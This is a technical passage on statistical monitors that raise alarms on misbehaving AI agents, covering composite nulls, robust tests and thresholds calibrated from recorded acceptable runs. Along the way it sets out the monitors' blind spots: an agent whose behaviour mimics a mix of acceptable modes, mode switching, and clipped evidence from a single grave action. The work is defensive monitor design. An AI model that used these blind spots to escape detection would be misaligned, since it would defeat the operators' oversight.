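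The monitor does not need to know the alternative in advance. The numerator can use a prediction for each step, as long as the monitor makes it before seeing the step. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, analyses a simple predictor for data with m possible values. It adds half an observation to the count of each value and uses the resulting frequencies as probabilities. Compared with knowing the true distribution, this lowers the logarithm of the evidence after n steps by about (m − 1)/2 × ln n, plus a constant. For code steps m is 2, so after 55 steps the reduction is about 2 plus the constant, while an alarm requires the logarithm to reach 4.6.

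Shekhar also gives a limit on how fast any valid test can be. If a test eventually catches every misbehaving agent, its average time to an alarm is at least

ln(1/α) / γ*,

where γ* is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the misbehaving distribution to any member of the null. In the chart example, the closest member is the 2% rate, with a divergence of 0.084, so the limit is about 55 steps. Adding the 50% rate to the null doesn't change it.

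Shekhar proves that universal inference with the add-half predictor approaches this limit as α tends to zero. The proof assumes independent observations with finitely many possible values, and a null that is closed and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For richer data, Shekhar uses multipliers of the form

exp(f(x)) / max over P in the null of E_P[exp(f(X))],

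where the monitor learns the function f from earlier observations. Each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 under every member of the null. This method approaches the same limit under further conditions, including a compact and convex null and a family of functions rich enough to approximate the best log-likelihood ratio. Computing the maximum can be infeasible for complicated data. Universal inference has a similar difficulty, because for most problems the monitor has to refit the null after every step.

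Universal inference also fixes the test of an interval null. Suppose scores are normal with variance 1, and means between −0.1 and 0.1 are acceptable. The denominator uses whichever mean in the interval is closest to the observed average. If the true mean is 0.3, the growth rate is (0.3 − 0.1)²/2, or 0.02, compared with 0.045 for a null of exactly zero. If we ignore the delay from learning the alternative, an alarm takes about 230 steps instead of about 100.

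### The reverse information projection

The largest null likelihood is a safe denominator, but often a larger one than necessary. For a fixed amount of data and a single alternative Q, one can find the best denominator by looking at all weighted averages of the null distributions. The average P* with the smallest divergence from Q, KL(Q‖P*), is called the reverse information projection of Q onto the null. If q and p* are the two likelihoods, the e-value is

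E* = q/p*.

E* is valid for every member P of the null because P* is as close to Q as possible, so moving a small amount of weight from P* to P can't reduce the divergence. The slope of the divergence at the start of that move is 1 − E_Q[p/p*]. This slope can't be negative, so E_Q[p/p*] is at most 1. E_Q[p/p*] is the sum of q × p/p* over all possible data, which is also the expected value of q/p* under P. The expected value of E* = q/p* under P is therefore at most 1.

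E* also has the largest expected logarithm under Q. Any other e-value E has an expected value of at most 1 under P*, because P* is an average of null distributions. E_Q[E/E*] equals E_{P*}[E], so it is also at most 1, and Jensen's inequality gives E_Q[log E] ≤ E_Q[log E*]. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf call the e-value with this property the numeraire, a finance term for the asset in which other prices are expressed. *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* (Zhang, Ramdas and Wang, 2023) describes a related result of Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen for composite alternatives. If a suitable worst-case prior exists, it yields the e-value with the best guaranteed growth over the alternatives.

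Like Wald's proposal, the numeraire averages the null's likelihoods, but its weights come from the geometry of the distributions rather than from how common each kind of agent is. The limit therefore holds for every member of the null.

The numeraire is never smaller than the universal inference e-value for the same data and alternative, because p* is a weighted average of null likelihoods and so can't exceed the largest of them.

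The chart example shows the difference for a block of two steps. The projection puts a weight of about 0.807 on the 2% rate and 0.193 on the 50% rate:

| Code steps in the pair | Misbehaving (10%) | Routine (2%) | Charts (50%) | Numeraire | Universal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 96.04% | 25% | 0.984 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 18% | 3.92% | 50% | 1.405 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.04% | 25% | 0.206 | 0.040 |

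The numeraire has an expected value of 1 for both kinds of acceptable agent. It rises only when exactly one of the two steps runs code, because routine work rarely produces that result and making charts often involves running code in both steps.

A monitor can multiply these numeraires from pair to pair, but the evidence grows by only about 0.016 per step, so an alarm takes roughly 290 steps. Universal inference over the whole run needs about 55 steps, because it chooses the best-fitting member once for the run instead of once for each pair. The numeraire for a run of exactly 25 steps would be at least as large as the universal inference evidence at step 25. But Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing exchangeability* that ratios of this kind are safe only for a fixed sample size. A monitor therefore can't calculate a new ratio after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 100.

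### The convex-hull limit

The numeraire in the chart example is useless for single steps. Mixing the null rates of 2% and 50% with weights of five-sixths and one-sixth gives exactly 10%, the misbehaving rate, so the projection P* equals the misbehaving distribution and the e-value is always 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle when the null contains finitely many distributions P₁, …, P_L. An e-value whose logarithm has a positive expected value under Q exists if and only if Q is outside their convex hull, which is the set of all averages

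w₁P₁ + … + w_L P_L

with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

One direction is easy to prove and holds for every test. If Q is such an average, the probability of an alarm under Q is the same average of the alarm probabilities under P₁, …, P_L. Each of those is at most α, so the test detects a misbehaving agent with probability at most α.

Suppose a compromised agent leaks customer data inside the code it writes for charts. Its pattern of code steps has the same distribution as routine work on five-sixths of tasks and as a chart request on the rest. A monitor that sees only which steps run code, and limits false alarms to 1% for both kinds of acceptable run, will catch this agent on at most 1% of tasks, however long each task lasts. Catching it more often requires other data, such as the contents of the code, or a null that limits how often charts appear across many tasks.

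This compromised agent runs code on 10% of steps on average, as does an agent that runs code with probability 10% at each step, independently of the other steps. But the compromised agent's long runs have code rates near either 2% or 50%, while the other agent's long runs have rates near 10%. Ramdas and colleagues make the same distinction with two coins that land heads 30% and 70% of the time. Choosing one coin and flipping it repeatedly gives a long sequence with about 30% or 70% heads, while choosing a coin at random before every flip gives about 50%.

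The convex-hull condition therefore depends on what counts as one observation. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows when longer blocks help, for independent observations from one distribution. A test that limits false alarms for every member of the null and eventually catches every alternative exists if and only if there is a countable list of events, each defined on a fixed number of observations, that meets one condition. For every alternative, the list must include an event that is more likely under that alternative than under any member of the null. In the chart example, the event "the first 100 steps include between 6 and 25 code steps" is enough.

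When the test exists, its average time to an alarm can be kept to at most a constant plus a multiple of ln(1/α). Ramdas also proves that pairs of observations always suffice for such a test if each observation has countably many possible values. A test built from pairs may be slow, as the 290 steps above illustrate. It is not known whether pairs always suffice for other data.

### Agents that switch between acceptable modes

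A convex average uses one member of the null for the whole run. A real agent may switch from one member's behavior to another's partway through, for example when a user asks a routine question and then wants a chart. A null is fork-convex if, for any two of its members, it also contains every agent that behaves like the first up to some step and like the second afterwards, even if the decision to switch is random or depends on what has happened so far.

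Ramdas and colleagues prove that a test supermartingale for a null is also one for the null's fork-convex hull, the smallest fork-convex set that contains the null. At each step, a test supermartingale is multiplied by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. An agent that switches between these distributions takes its next step according to one of them, or a random choice among them, so the expected factor is still at most 1.

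This extra protection can remove all of a test's power. An agent could choose its rate afresh before every step, picking 2% with probability five-sixths and 50% with probability one-sixth. It would then have a 10% chance of running code at each step, independently of the other steps, which makes it indistinguishable from the misbehaving agent. Any test supermartingale for the two rates that the monitor updates after every step therefore reaches 100 with probability at most 1% for the misbehaving agent too. Universal inference catches the misbehaving agent because it uses an e-process that isn't a supermartingale.

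Ramdas and colleagues found an even more extreme case, the null that coin flips are independent with a fixed but unknown chance of heads. Its fork-convex hull contains every distribution over sequences of flips, so a test supermartingale for this null can never increase. Yet universal inference easily detects a coin that strictly alternates between tails and heads. The best-fitting coin for 2n such flips is fair and gives them a probability of only 1/2^(2n), and the evidence against the null passes 100 on the seventh flip.

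An operator therefore has to decide whether switching is acceptable. If switching at every step is acceptable, the agent with a 10% code rate belongs in the null, and no valid test can catch it with probability above 1%. If the operator leaves switching out of the null but acceptable agents do switch, universal inference produces false alarms. Suppose an agent runs code once in 40 routine steps, then five times in the next ten while it draws a chart. Neither 2% nor 50% fits all 50 steps, so the evidence reaches about 370.

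Expanding the null to include runs with a single switch solves this problem. The denominator then also covers every possible switch point, including one after step 40, which lowers the evidence to about 0.001. The misbehaving agent remains outside the expanded null because, over a long run, a constant rate of 10% is distinguishable from a rate of 2% followed by one of 50%.

The pair multipliers are another compromise, with an expected value of at most 1 for any agent that keeps to one mode within each pair, however often it switches between pairs. If the agent changes from routine work to a chart in the middle of a pair, the expected value is about 1.19 and the guarantee fails. If each user request involves only one mode, the operator can use whole requests as blocks and let the agent switch modes between requests. Longer blocks generally give faster growth per step, but this kind of monitor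 can raise an alarm only at the end of a block.

### What these tests still assume

A worst-case guarantee covers only the distributions in the null. If users start sending legitimate requests for which the agent runs code on 10% of steps, the test with rates of 2% and 50% eventually raises an alarm on every long run of that kind. Some tests allow for small omissions by extending the guarantee to every distribution within a chosen distance of the null, which further reduces their power.

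The distributions in the null must also describe how steps depend on one another. Suppose that in routine work the agent runs each script twice, once to test it and once for the result, so code steps always come in pairs. A new pair begins with probability 1% at each step that isn't the second of a pair, so the overall code rate is still about 2%. Two scripts now produce four code steps, and the universal inference test raises a false alarm within 25 steps about 2.1% of the time. That is about 15 times the rate for independent steps, and already twice the limit that was supposed to hold for an unlimited run.

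An operator who knows about these pairs can build them into the null's likelihood. But universal inference and the reverse information projection both need the probability of the data under every member of the null. This probability is available for flags and simple counts, but not for the text an agent writes or the scores a language model assigns to it. Tests of nulls that restrict only an average rate, given the past, do not need a full likelihood.

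## Tests that tolerate a bounded departure from the null

Robust tests extend the false-alarm guarantee to distributions outside the null that are close enough to one in it. The idea comes from Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), which replaces each hypothesis with a neighbourhood of distributions around it.

The ordinary SPRT needs this protection because one extreme likelihood ratio can decide the outcome. Suppose acceptable scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and misbehaviour raises the mean to 1. A score of x then multiplies the evidence by exp(x − ½). A single score of 5.2, perhaps from a formatting error that the verifier mishandled, multiplies the evidence by about 110 and can raise an alarm on its own. A score of −5 divides the evidence by about 245.

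### Two kinds of neighbourhood

Huber's first neighbourhood is ε-contamination. Each observation comes from the assumed distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from some arbitrary distribution H with probability ε:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH.

The second uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The neighbourhood contains every distribution within ε of P, which includes all the ε-contaminated versions of P and others.

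For flags, the total variation distance is the difference between two flag rates. With ε = 0.02, the total variation neighbourhood of a 2% flag rate runs from 0% to 4%, and that of a 10% rate runs from 8% to 12%. The contamination neighbourhoods are narrower, from 1.96% to 3.96% for the 2% rate and from 9.8% to 11.8% for the 10% rate, because contamination can remove only a fiftieth of the original flags.

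The two neighbourhoods must not overlap, because no test can tell the hypotheses apart under a distribution that belongs to both. This requires ε to be less than half the total variation distance between the original hypotheses. Here that distance is 0.08, so ε must be below 0.04. At 0.04, a flag rate of 6% would count as both acceptable and misbehaving.

### The least favourable pair

Huber looked for the two distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are hardest to tell apart. A pair is least favourable if, for every likelihood ratio test between its members, the acceptable member produces the most false alarms of any distribution in its neighbourhood and the misbehaving member produces the most missed detections of any in its own. The error rates of such a test for this pair are therefore the highest it can have anywhere in the two neighbourhoods.

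The likelihood ratio of the least favourable pair is a clipped version of the original:

max(c′, min(c″, p₁/p₀)).

Likelihood ratios above c″ count as c″, and those below c′ count as c′. The limits come from assuming that an adversary can contaminate a fraction ε of acceptable behaviour. The adversary does the most damage by adding outcomes that look most like misbehaviour. This makes those outcomes more common under the null, which lowers their likelihood ratios until they all equal c″. The lower limit c′ arises in the same way when the adversary disguises misbehaviour.

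For ε-contamination, c″ solves

(1 − ε) × {P₀[p₁/p₀ < c″] + P₁[p₁/p₀ ≥ c″]/c″} = 1,

which makes the contaminated null probabilities sum to 1. In the flag example this becomes 0.98 × (0.98 + 0.10/c″) = 1, so c″ is about 2.47, the ratio of 9.8% to 3.96%.

For the normal scores above, clipping costs little when ε is small. If misbehaving agents' scores really do have mean 1 and no contamination, the costs are:

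| ε | Largest multiplier | Growth rate per step | Estimated steps to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SPRT) | No limit | 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 10.1 | 0.49 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 0.44 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.23 | 20 |

Least favourable pairs don't exist for every kind of neighbourhood. According to *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), a review of the field, Huber and Volker Strassen found a general condition in 1973 that is sufficient and, in a certain sense, necessary for such tests to exist.

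### The flag monitor with a margin of two percentage points

With ε = 0.02 in total variation, the least favourable flag rates are 4% and 8%. A flag now multiplies the evidence by 0.08/0.04, or 2, instead of 5. An unflagged step multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958. If an acceptable agent's flag probability at the next step is p, the expected multiplier is

2p + 0.958(1 − p) = 0.958 + 1.042p,

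which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 4%. The 1% limit on false alarms therefore holds with a threshold of 100, provided that the flag probability at every step, given the past, is no more than 4%. For the original monitor, a constant rate of 4% meant a false-alarm rate of 25% in a long run.

The log evidence against an agent flagged on 10% of steps now rises by about 0.031 per step instead of 0.084, so the estimated time to an alarm increases from 55 steps to 149. That is still shorter than the roughly 200 steps needed with the original multipliers and a threshold raised to 22 million.

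On short tasks, however, the monitor has almost no power. It catches 0.2% of these agents within 25 steps, compared with 24% for the original monitor. Within 105 steps it catches 32%, compared with 87%.

The cost rises steeply as ε approaches 0.04:

| ε | Acceptable flag rates | Misbehaving flag rates start at | Multiplier for a flag | Fewest flags for an alarm | Estimated steps to catch an agent flagged at 10% |
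|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 2% | 10% | 5 | 3 | 55 |
| 0.01 | Up to 3% | 9% | 3 | 5 | 88 |
| 0.02 | Up to 4% | 8% | 2 | 7 | 149 |
| 0.03 | Up to 5% | 7% | 1.4 | 14 | 318 |

Part of this delay comes from designing the test for the misbehaving agent that is hardest to detect. If an agent triggers flags on 20% of steps, the test of 4% against 8% needs about 44 steps, while a test of 4% against 20% would need about 26. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops a sequential procedure that adapts to the data instead of relying on a single worst-case pair. It covers observations with finitely many possible values, such as flags.

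### Control at a chosen level, at any stopping time

Huber's sequential test has two boundaries, but he did not explain how to set them for a chosen false-alarm rate. He also considered only hypotheses that each contain a single distribution before they are widened. In *Robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, Saha and Ramdas (2025) set out to remove both limitations.

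Their first solution relies on a property of total variation distance. If a quantity always lies between c′ and c″, moving its distribution by ε changes its expected value by at most (c″ − c′)ε. Saha and Ramdas therefore divide each clipped ratio by

E_{P₀}[clipped ratio] + (c″ − c′)ε.

The result has an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution within ε of P₀. Multiplying these results gives a test supermartingale, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to α at any stopping time.

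In the flag example, they would start from the contamination multipliers, 2.47 and 0.939, and divide both by 1.0006. This correction extends the null from 3.96% to 4%. The resulting test catches an agent flagged at 10% in about 137 steps instead of 149, because its alternative is a flag rate of 9.8% rather than 8%. But it takes about 325 steps instead of 283 to catch an agent flagged at 8%.

In a revised version, Saha and Ramdas prove that a least favourable pair doesn't need the correction, because its likelihood ratio is already an e-value for the whole null. This ratio also has the largest guaranteed growth rate. Huber's clipped ratio is therefore an e-value as it stands, which is what a monitor needs.

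The guarantee holds even if the departure changes at every step and depends on everything that has happened so far, because the expected multiplier never exceeds 1. For example, an acceptable agent might have a flag probability of 1% while the evidence against it is low and 4% once the evidence exceeds 50.

For a composite null, Saha and Ramdas use a least favourable pair when one exists. Otherwise they clip the numeraire, which is the optimal e-value for the original null, and divide the clipped value by the sum of its largest expected value under any member of the null and (c″ − c′)ε. If the alternative is unknown, they estimate it from earlier observations with a method that outliers can't distort much, such as the median. Under some conditions, the growth rate approaches that of the best non-robust test as ε tends to zero.

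The largest expected value often has no formula, so Saha and Ramdas approximate it with a grid of null distributions and random samples. If the approximation is too low, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Clipping also can't add power that the original e-value lacks. In the earlier example of an agent that runs code on 2% or 50% of steps, the numeraire for a single step is always 1, both before and after clipping.

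### What the simulations tested

Saha and Ramdas tested their method on simulated data. In the main experiment, the null was a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the alternative had mean 1. They replaced 1% of the null data with draws from a Cauchy distribution centred on −1 with scale 10, which produces frequent extreme values, and set ε to 0.01 to match. The evidence from the robust method did not grow, while the evidence from the ordinary method fluctuated wildly.

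A calculation shows that 1% contamination with Cauchy draws raises the ordinary test's false-alarm rate in an unlimited run from at most 1% to 100%, even though the contamination is centred slightly on the acceptable side. Cauchy draws have such heavy tails that their average never converges. However long the run, there is about a 6% chance that they have outweighed all the normal data and pushed the log evidence above zero. The log evidence therefore keeps returning above zero and eventually passes any threshold.

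In other experiments, Saha and Ramdas contaminated data from the alternative at rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and varied the alternative's mean from 0.25 to 1. They also tested a composite null with means from −0.5 to 0.5 and, at 10% contamination, data with 5, 10 and 15 dimensions. The robust evidence grew steadily in every experiment, and faster with less contamination or a larger separation. Learning the alternative from the data barely slowed this growth.

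These results are plots averaged over ten simulation runs, with no measured error rates. Even if none of the ten runs had produced a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate would be 26%. The guarantee comes from the proof, not from these simulations. The simulations also never set ε below the true contamination rate, which is the mistake an operator would worry about most.

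### Agents that depart for many steps in a row

Agent data may not fit the model as well as simulated data do. The model suits a checker that occasionally misreads a harmless step, as long as its mistakes are spread out. If such mistakes add at most two percentage points to the flag probability at each step, whatever happened before, the margin of 0.02 covers them.

It also limits how much an isolated step entirely outside the neighbourhood can raise the probability of a false alarm. Such a step can at most double the evidence, so an alarm requires the other steps to bring the evidence to at least 50, which happens with probability at most 1/50. One such step raises the limit on false alarms from 1% to at most 2%, and k such steps raise it to at most 2^k%. With the original multipliers the limit would be 5^k%, and with unclipped normal scores there would be no useful limit.

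However, an agent's unusual steps tend to cluster, because a new task or a broken tool affects every step that follows. In the earlier example, a broken tool causes a flag at every step for 2% of acceptable agents. The average flag rate is well inside the neighbourhood, but the rate after a first flag is outside it. The robust monitor raises an alarm on the seventh flag instead of the third, so it still raises a false alarm on every one of those agents.

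Clipping doesn't help with repeated evidence either. In the earlier example, where one odd tool call lowers eight scores, each low score multiplies the evidence by only 1.8, so capping each multiplier at 2 has no effect.

Some acceptable behaviour is too far from the usual rate for any permissible ε to cover. The customer-support agent usually runs code on 2% of steps but on 50% while drawing charts, a difference of 0.48, and the largest permissible ε is below 0.04. The operator therefore still has to include chart-drawing in the null as a separate case.

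A small but persistent shift beyond ε also breaks the guarantee. If acceptable agents trigger flags on 5% of steps, the exponent h for the robust monitor is about 0.41, and the false-alarm rate over a long run is between 11% and 15%. Above a flag rate of about 5.8%, the evidence drifts upwards and a false alarm is certain. The original monitor reached that point at 5.03%, so the margin of two percentage points raised the threshold by less than one percentage point.

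### Choosing ε

The theory assumes that ε is known, but no one provides a value for it. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, construct intervals for a mean that remain valid at every stopping time when the data are within ε of a distribution with bounded variance. They make this assumption too, and could find no earlier work that either avoided it or proved it necessary.

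An operator can estimate a suitable ε for flags from recordings. If 300 independent steps from acceptable agents contain six flags, the observed rate is 2% and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3.9%, which supports ε = 0.02. Supporting ε = 0.01 takes about 900 steps at the same observed rate. These figures bound only the average rate under the recorded conditions, not the rate on new tasks or the probability of a second flag after a first.

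For continuous scores, recordings alone can't provide an upper limit on the total variation distance between the true distribution and the assumed one. Suppose the assumed distribution is normal, but each score is picked at random from a fixed list of a billion normal draws. A few hundred scores would look normally distributed, but the total variation distance is 1, because the scores always fall on the list and a true normal draw almost never does. Grouping scores into a few bins avoids this problem but loses some information.

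Setting a large ε by default is risky because it also limits how precise an estimate can be, however much data is collected. Wang and Ramdas prove that, for some distributions, a robust interval for the mean is unlikely ever to become narrower than σ√ε, where σ is the known upper bound on the standard deviation. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.02, this width is about 0.14.

An operator can also calculate the evidence for several values of ε. For an agent with 12 flags in 60 steps, the evidence is about 530 for ε = 0.02, 99 for ε = 0.025 and 20 for ε = 0.03. The operator can therefore say with 99% confidence that this agent's departure is larger than about 2.5 percentage points. A reviewer must then decide whether an acceptable agent on this task could plausibly have a flag rate above 4.5%. This is easier than choosing ε in advance, but the decision is no longer automatic.

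### What one grave action can prove

Protection against strange but harmless steps also weakens the evidence from a single catastrophic one. For any action, the null with neighbourhood ε includes an acceptable agent that takes it with probability at least ε. An e-value must average at most 1 for that agent too, so it can't exceed 1/ε after that one action. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 50, so no single step can take the evidence from 1 to 100, however unlikely the action was under the original null. The flag monitor's limit is 2. It needs at least seven flags, within the first 12 steps, whereas the original monitor needed three within the first five.

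One reply is that some actions are never acceptable, so a fixed rule should handle them instead of a statistical test. If an agent starts to delete a production database, software can block the action immediately. This works well for actions that the operator can list in advance and that software can recognise reliably. A fixed rule also reacts the same way no matter how well the agent behaved earlier.

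A likelihood ratio lacks that last property even without clipping. Suppose acceptable agents appear to take a grave action on 0.01% of steps and misbehaving agents on 1%. The action multiplies the evidence by 100, which is enough to raise an alarm if it occurs at the first step. But each ordinary step multiplies the evidence by about 0.99, so after 50 ordinary steps the same action raises the evidence to only 61.

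The fixed rule still contributes false alarms if it misidentifies actions. An error probability of 0.01% per step adds up to about 1% over 100 steps, which doubles the limit on the monitor's total false-alarm probability to 2%. To restore a 1% limit, the operator could allow 0.5% for each part. The rule would then need an error probability of about 0.005% per step, and the flag monitor would need a threshold of 200, which takes at least eight flags to reach.

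A rule also can't cover actions whose acceptability depends on context. Deleting a database may be correct in a test environment, and an authorised user may have asked the agent to email customer data. Rules therefore catch the clearest cases, but a serious action that no rule lists still counts as one clipped observation.

### Other ways to measure closeness

Total variation distance suits data with occasional outliers. Robustness is harder to obtain under Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may seem more natural when the assumed distribution has slightly the wrong shape throughout. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that tests with the best worst-case performance don't always exist for Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods.

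Gül and Zoubir (2015), in *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, derive a test for Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods that has the best worst-case error for a single observation. They then multiply its likelihood ratios in a sequential test and find that the guarantee no longer holds. In simulations with two normal distributions and a divergence limit of 0.01, data from another distribution in the same neighbourhood produced a higher false-alarm rate than data from the supposed worst-case distribution for almost every pair of thresholds.

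Huber's pair avoids this because no distribution in the null neighbourhood gives large multipliers more often than the least favourable one does. One can therefore simulate both with the same random numbers so that the evidence under the least favourable distribution is never the lower of the two, and so reaches the alarm threshold no later than the other. The Kullback–Leibler pair lacks this ordering, so a distribution that is less harmful in one step can do more harm over many.

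Even Huber's test is not always the fastest in the worst case. Gül and Zoubir cite a counterexample in which another distribution in the neighbourhood takes longer to test than the least favourable one. Quang (1985), in *Robust Sequential Testing*, proves that the pair is least favourable for the expected sample size in the limit, under regularity conditions and if the limiting error probabilities don't exceed one half.

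An operator could convert a Kullback–Leibler limit into a total variation limit and use Huber's test. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of r implies a total variation distance of at most √(r/2). But this bound can be very loose. A flag rate of 4% has a divergence of about 0.0079 from a rate of 2%, which gives a total variation limit of 0.063. That limit is about three times the true distance of 0.02, and too large for the flag test.

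Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2023), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, avoid choosing ε by changing the hypothesis. They accept that every distribution in the model may be wrong and look for the one closest to the true distribution. Their method splits the data into two parts and tests which candidates fit relatively well. With only two candidates, it tests whether the assumed null or the assumed alternative is closer to the true distribution.

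In the flag example, a true flag rate below 5.03% is closer to 2% than to 10% in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The original monitor's log evidence has no drift at 5.03%, but that monitor is not a valid test of whether the true rate is closer to 2%, because its guarantee holds only for flag rates up to 2%. A valid sequential version could test 5.03% against 10% and would take about 226 steps to catch an agent with a 10% flag rate. The dividing line depends on the measure of closeness, and with total variation it would be 6%.

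A test of relative fit checks whether an agent's behavior is closer to the null or to the alternative, which does not determine whether the behavior is acceptable. If routine agents run code on 2% of steps and misbehaving agents on 10%, the test would count an agent that runs code on 50% of steps to draw charts as misbehaving, because 50% is closer to 10% than to 2%. It would also pass a harmful agent that runs code on 4% of steps.

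## Thresholds set from recorded acceptable runs

Composite and robust tests keep the theoretical threshold of 1/α valid by changing how the evidence is calculated. An operator can instead leave the evidence unchanged and set the threshold from recorded acceptable runs. The operator runs the monitor on each recording, notes the highest value it reaches, and places the threshold near the top of those values. The monitor raises a false alarm on an acceptable run exactly when the run's highest value passes the threshold, so repeated checking needs no separate correction.

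The statistic can be an estimated likelihood ratio, a raw verifier score or something else. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, uses the highest smoothed anomaly score from each run of a two-armed robot. Each run contributes a single number, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

### The new run's place in the ranking

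Suppose an operator records the monitor's highest value in each of 100 acceptable runs and sets the alarm threshold at the fifth-highest of these values. If these runs and a new acceptable run are exchangeable, the new run's highest value is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks, barring ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm probability is 5/101, or 4.95%. Ties can lower this probability but not raise it, provided that the monitor raises an alarm only when a value exceeds the threshold.

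Conformal risk control extends this argument from alarms to other losses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, allow any loss that has an upper bound and never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. For false alarms with a limit of ε, the method selects the lowest threshold that satisfies

(recorded runs that would trigger an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

If the operator could include the new run when choosing the threshold, so that at most a share ε of all n + 1 runs triggered an alarm, the new run's false-alarm probability would be at most ε, because it is no more likely than any other run to be among those that trigger one. The operator can't see the new run in advance, so the "+ 1" counts it as triggering an alarm. The resulting threshold is at least as high as the one chosen with the new run included, and raising a threshold never adds a false alarm.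 With 100 runs and a limit of 5%, at most four recorded runs may trigger an alarm, so the threshold is again the fifth-highest value.

### A limit on average, or for most sets of recordings

The 4.95% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as over new runs. An operator may use one set of recordings for months, and the true rate for that set may be higher than the average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives the distribution of the true false-alarm rate across sets of independent recordings. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n values with no ties, the true rate follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. When the threshold is the fifth-highest of 100 values, the true rate exceeds 5% for 44% of sets and exceeds 8.9% for one set in twenty.

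E-valuator aims for a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings, the true false-alarm rate is at most α. Sadhuka and colleagues call their procedure probably approximately correct (PAC) thresholding. It uses only the recordings that did not train the likelihood ratio, and it has three steps:

1. For each successful run, record the highest ratio it reached, and sort these n values from lowest to highest.
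2. Find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability at most δ.
3. Use the k-th lowest value as the threshold. If no k qualifies, never raise an alarm.

To see why, let q be the lowest value that at least a share 1 − α of acceptable runs do not exceed. A threshold can break the limit only if it is below q. The k-th lowest recorded value is below q only if at least k of the n recorded values are. Each value is below q with probability at most 1 − α, and Step 2 ensures that the probability of k or more being below q is at most δ.

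Schirmer and colleagues use the upper-confidence-bound method from Bates and others, which gives the same kind of guarantee. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate at each threshold, then picks the most sensitive threshold whose limit is at most ε. An exact binomial limit would reproduce e-valuator's threshold. Schirmer and colleagues instead use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also covers losses between 0 and 1 but is looser when each run either raises an alarm or doesn't.

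The table compares the three methods with 100 recorded runs, a limit of 5% and, for the last two methods, 95% confidence. The figures in the final column hold if each run's highest score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the mean is 2 higher for misbehaving runs than for acceptable ones.

| Method | Recorded runs above the threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 5% | Misbehaving runs caught |
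|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 4.95% | 44% | 62% |
| E-valuator's algorithm | 1 | 1.98% | 3.7% | 44% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 0 | 0.99% | 0.6% | 32% |

The high-confidence guarantee requires independent runs, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeability. A hundred recordings of near-identical tasks contain much less information than the hundred independent runs assumed in the binomial calculation.

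### The smallest usable set of recordings

The highest recorded value is the strictest threshold that the recordings can supply. It lies below q only if all n values do, which happens with probability at most (1 − α)^n. The guarantee therefore requires (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α and δ both at 5%, this is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 independent acceptable runs. With the same confidence, a 10% limit needs 29 runs and a 1% limit needs 299. If the limit only has to hold on average, the operator needs just 1/α − 1 runs, which is 9, 19 and 99 for limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. *ConfGuard* (2026) used 50 engines to calibrate a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. That was too few for a 1% limit, so at that limit the threshold was infinite and the monitor never intervened.

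Sadhuka and colleagues convert their guarantee into a limit on the average false-alarm rate, which requires more data. The threshold fails with probability at most δ and otherwise allows a false-alarm rate of at most α, so the average rate is at most α + δ. In their experiments, α was nine-tenths of the intended limit and δ one-tenth. For an intended limit of 1%, this split requires at least 765 successful runs just to set the threshold, compared with 99 for conformal risk control. The extra strictness probably helps explain why e-valuator's false-alarm rate on HotpotQA was only 0.31 when the limit was 0.4.

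With enough runs, the threshold is finite, but the monitor may still catch no failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports on 48 trained monitors across four agent benchmarks, each calibrated to a 10% false-alarm limit. Twenty-five of them never raised an alarm in testing. These monitors sorted runs into a few risk states, and successful runs reached the riskiest state so often that no threshold within the limit could raise an alarm there. The best monitor, on a customer-service benchmark, caught 84% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

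### What the null hypothesis has become

With a calibrated threshold, the null hypothesis is that a deployed acceptable run comes from the same population as the recorded ones. It no longer includes any assumption about flag rates, score distributions or expected multipliers.

Setting the threshold from recorded acceptable runs protects the operator from a badly estimated likelihood ratio. If a learned ratio's logarithms are five times too large, for example, the recorded runs' scores are inflated by the same factor, so the calibrated threshold rises to match and the monitor raises the same alarms it would have raised with the correct scale. A poor ratio can reduce the monitor's power, but it does not invalidate the control of false alarms. The operator must finish building the ratio before looking at the threshold recordings, because trying ten verifiers on the same recordings and keeping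 the one that looks best breaks the symmetry between old and new runs.

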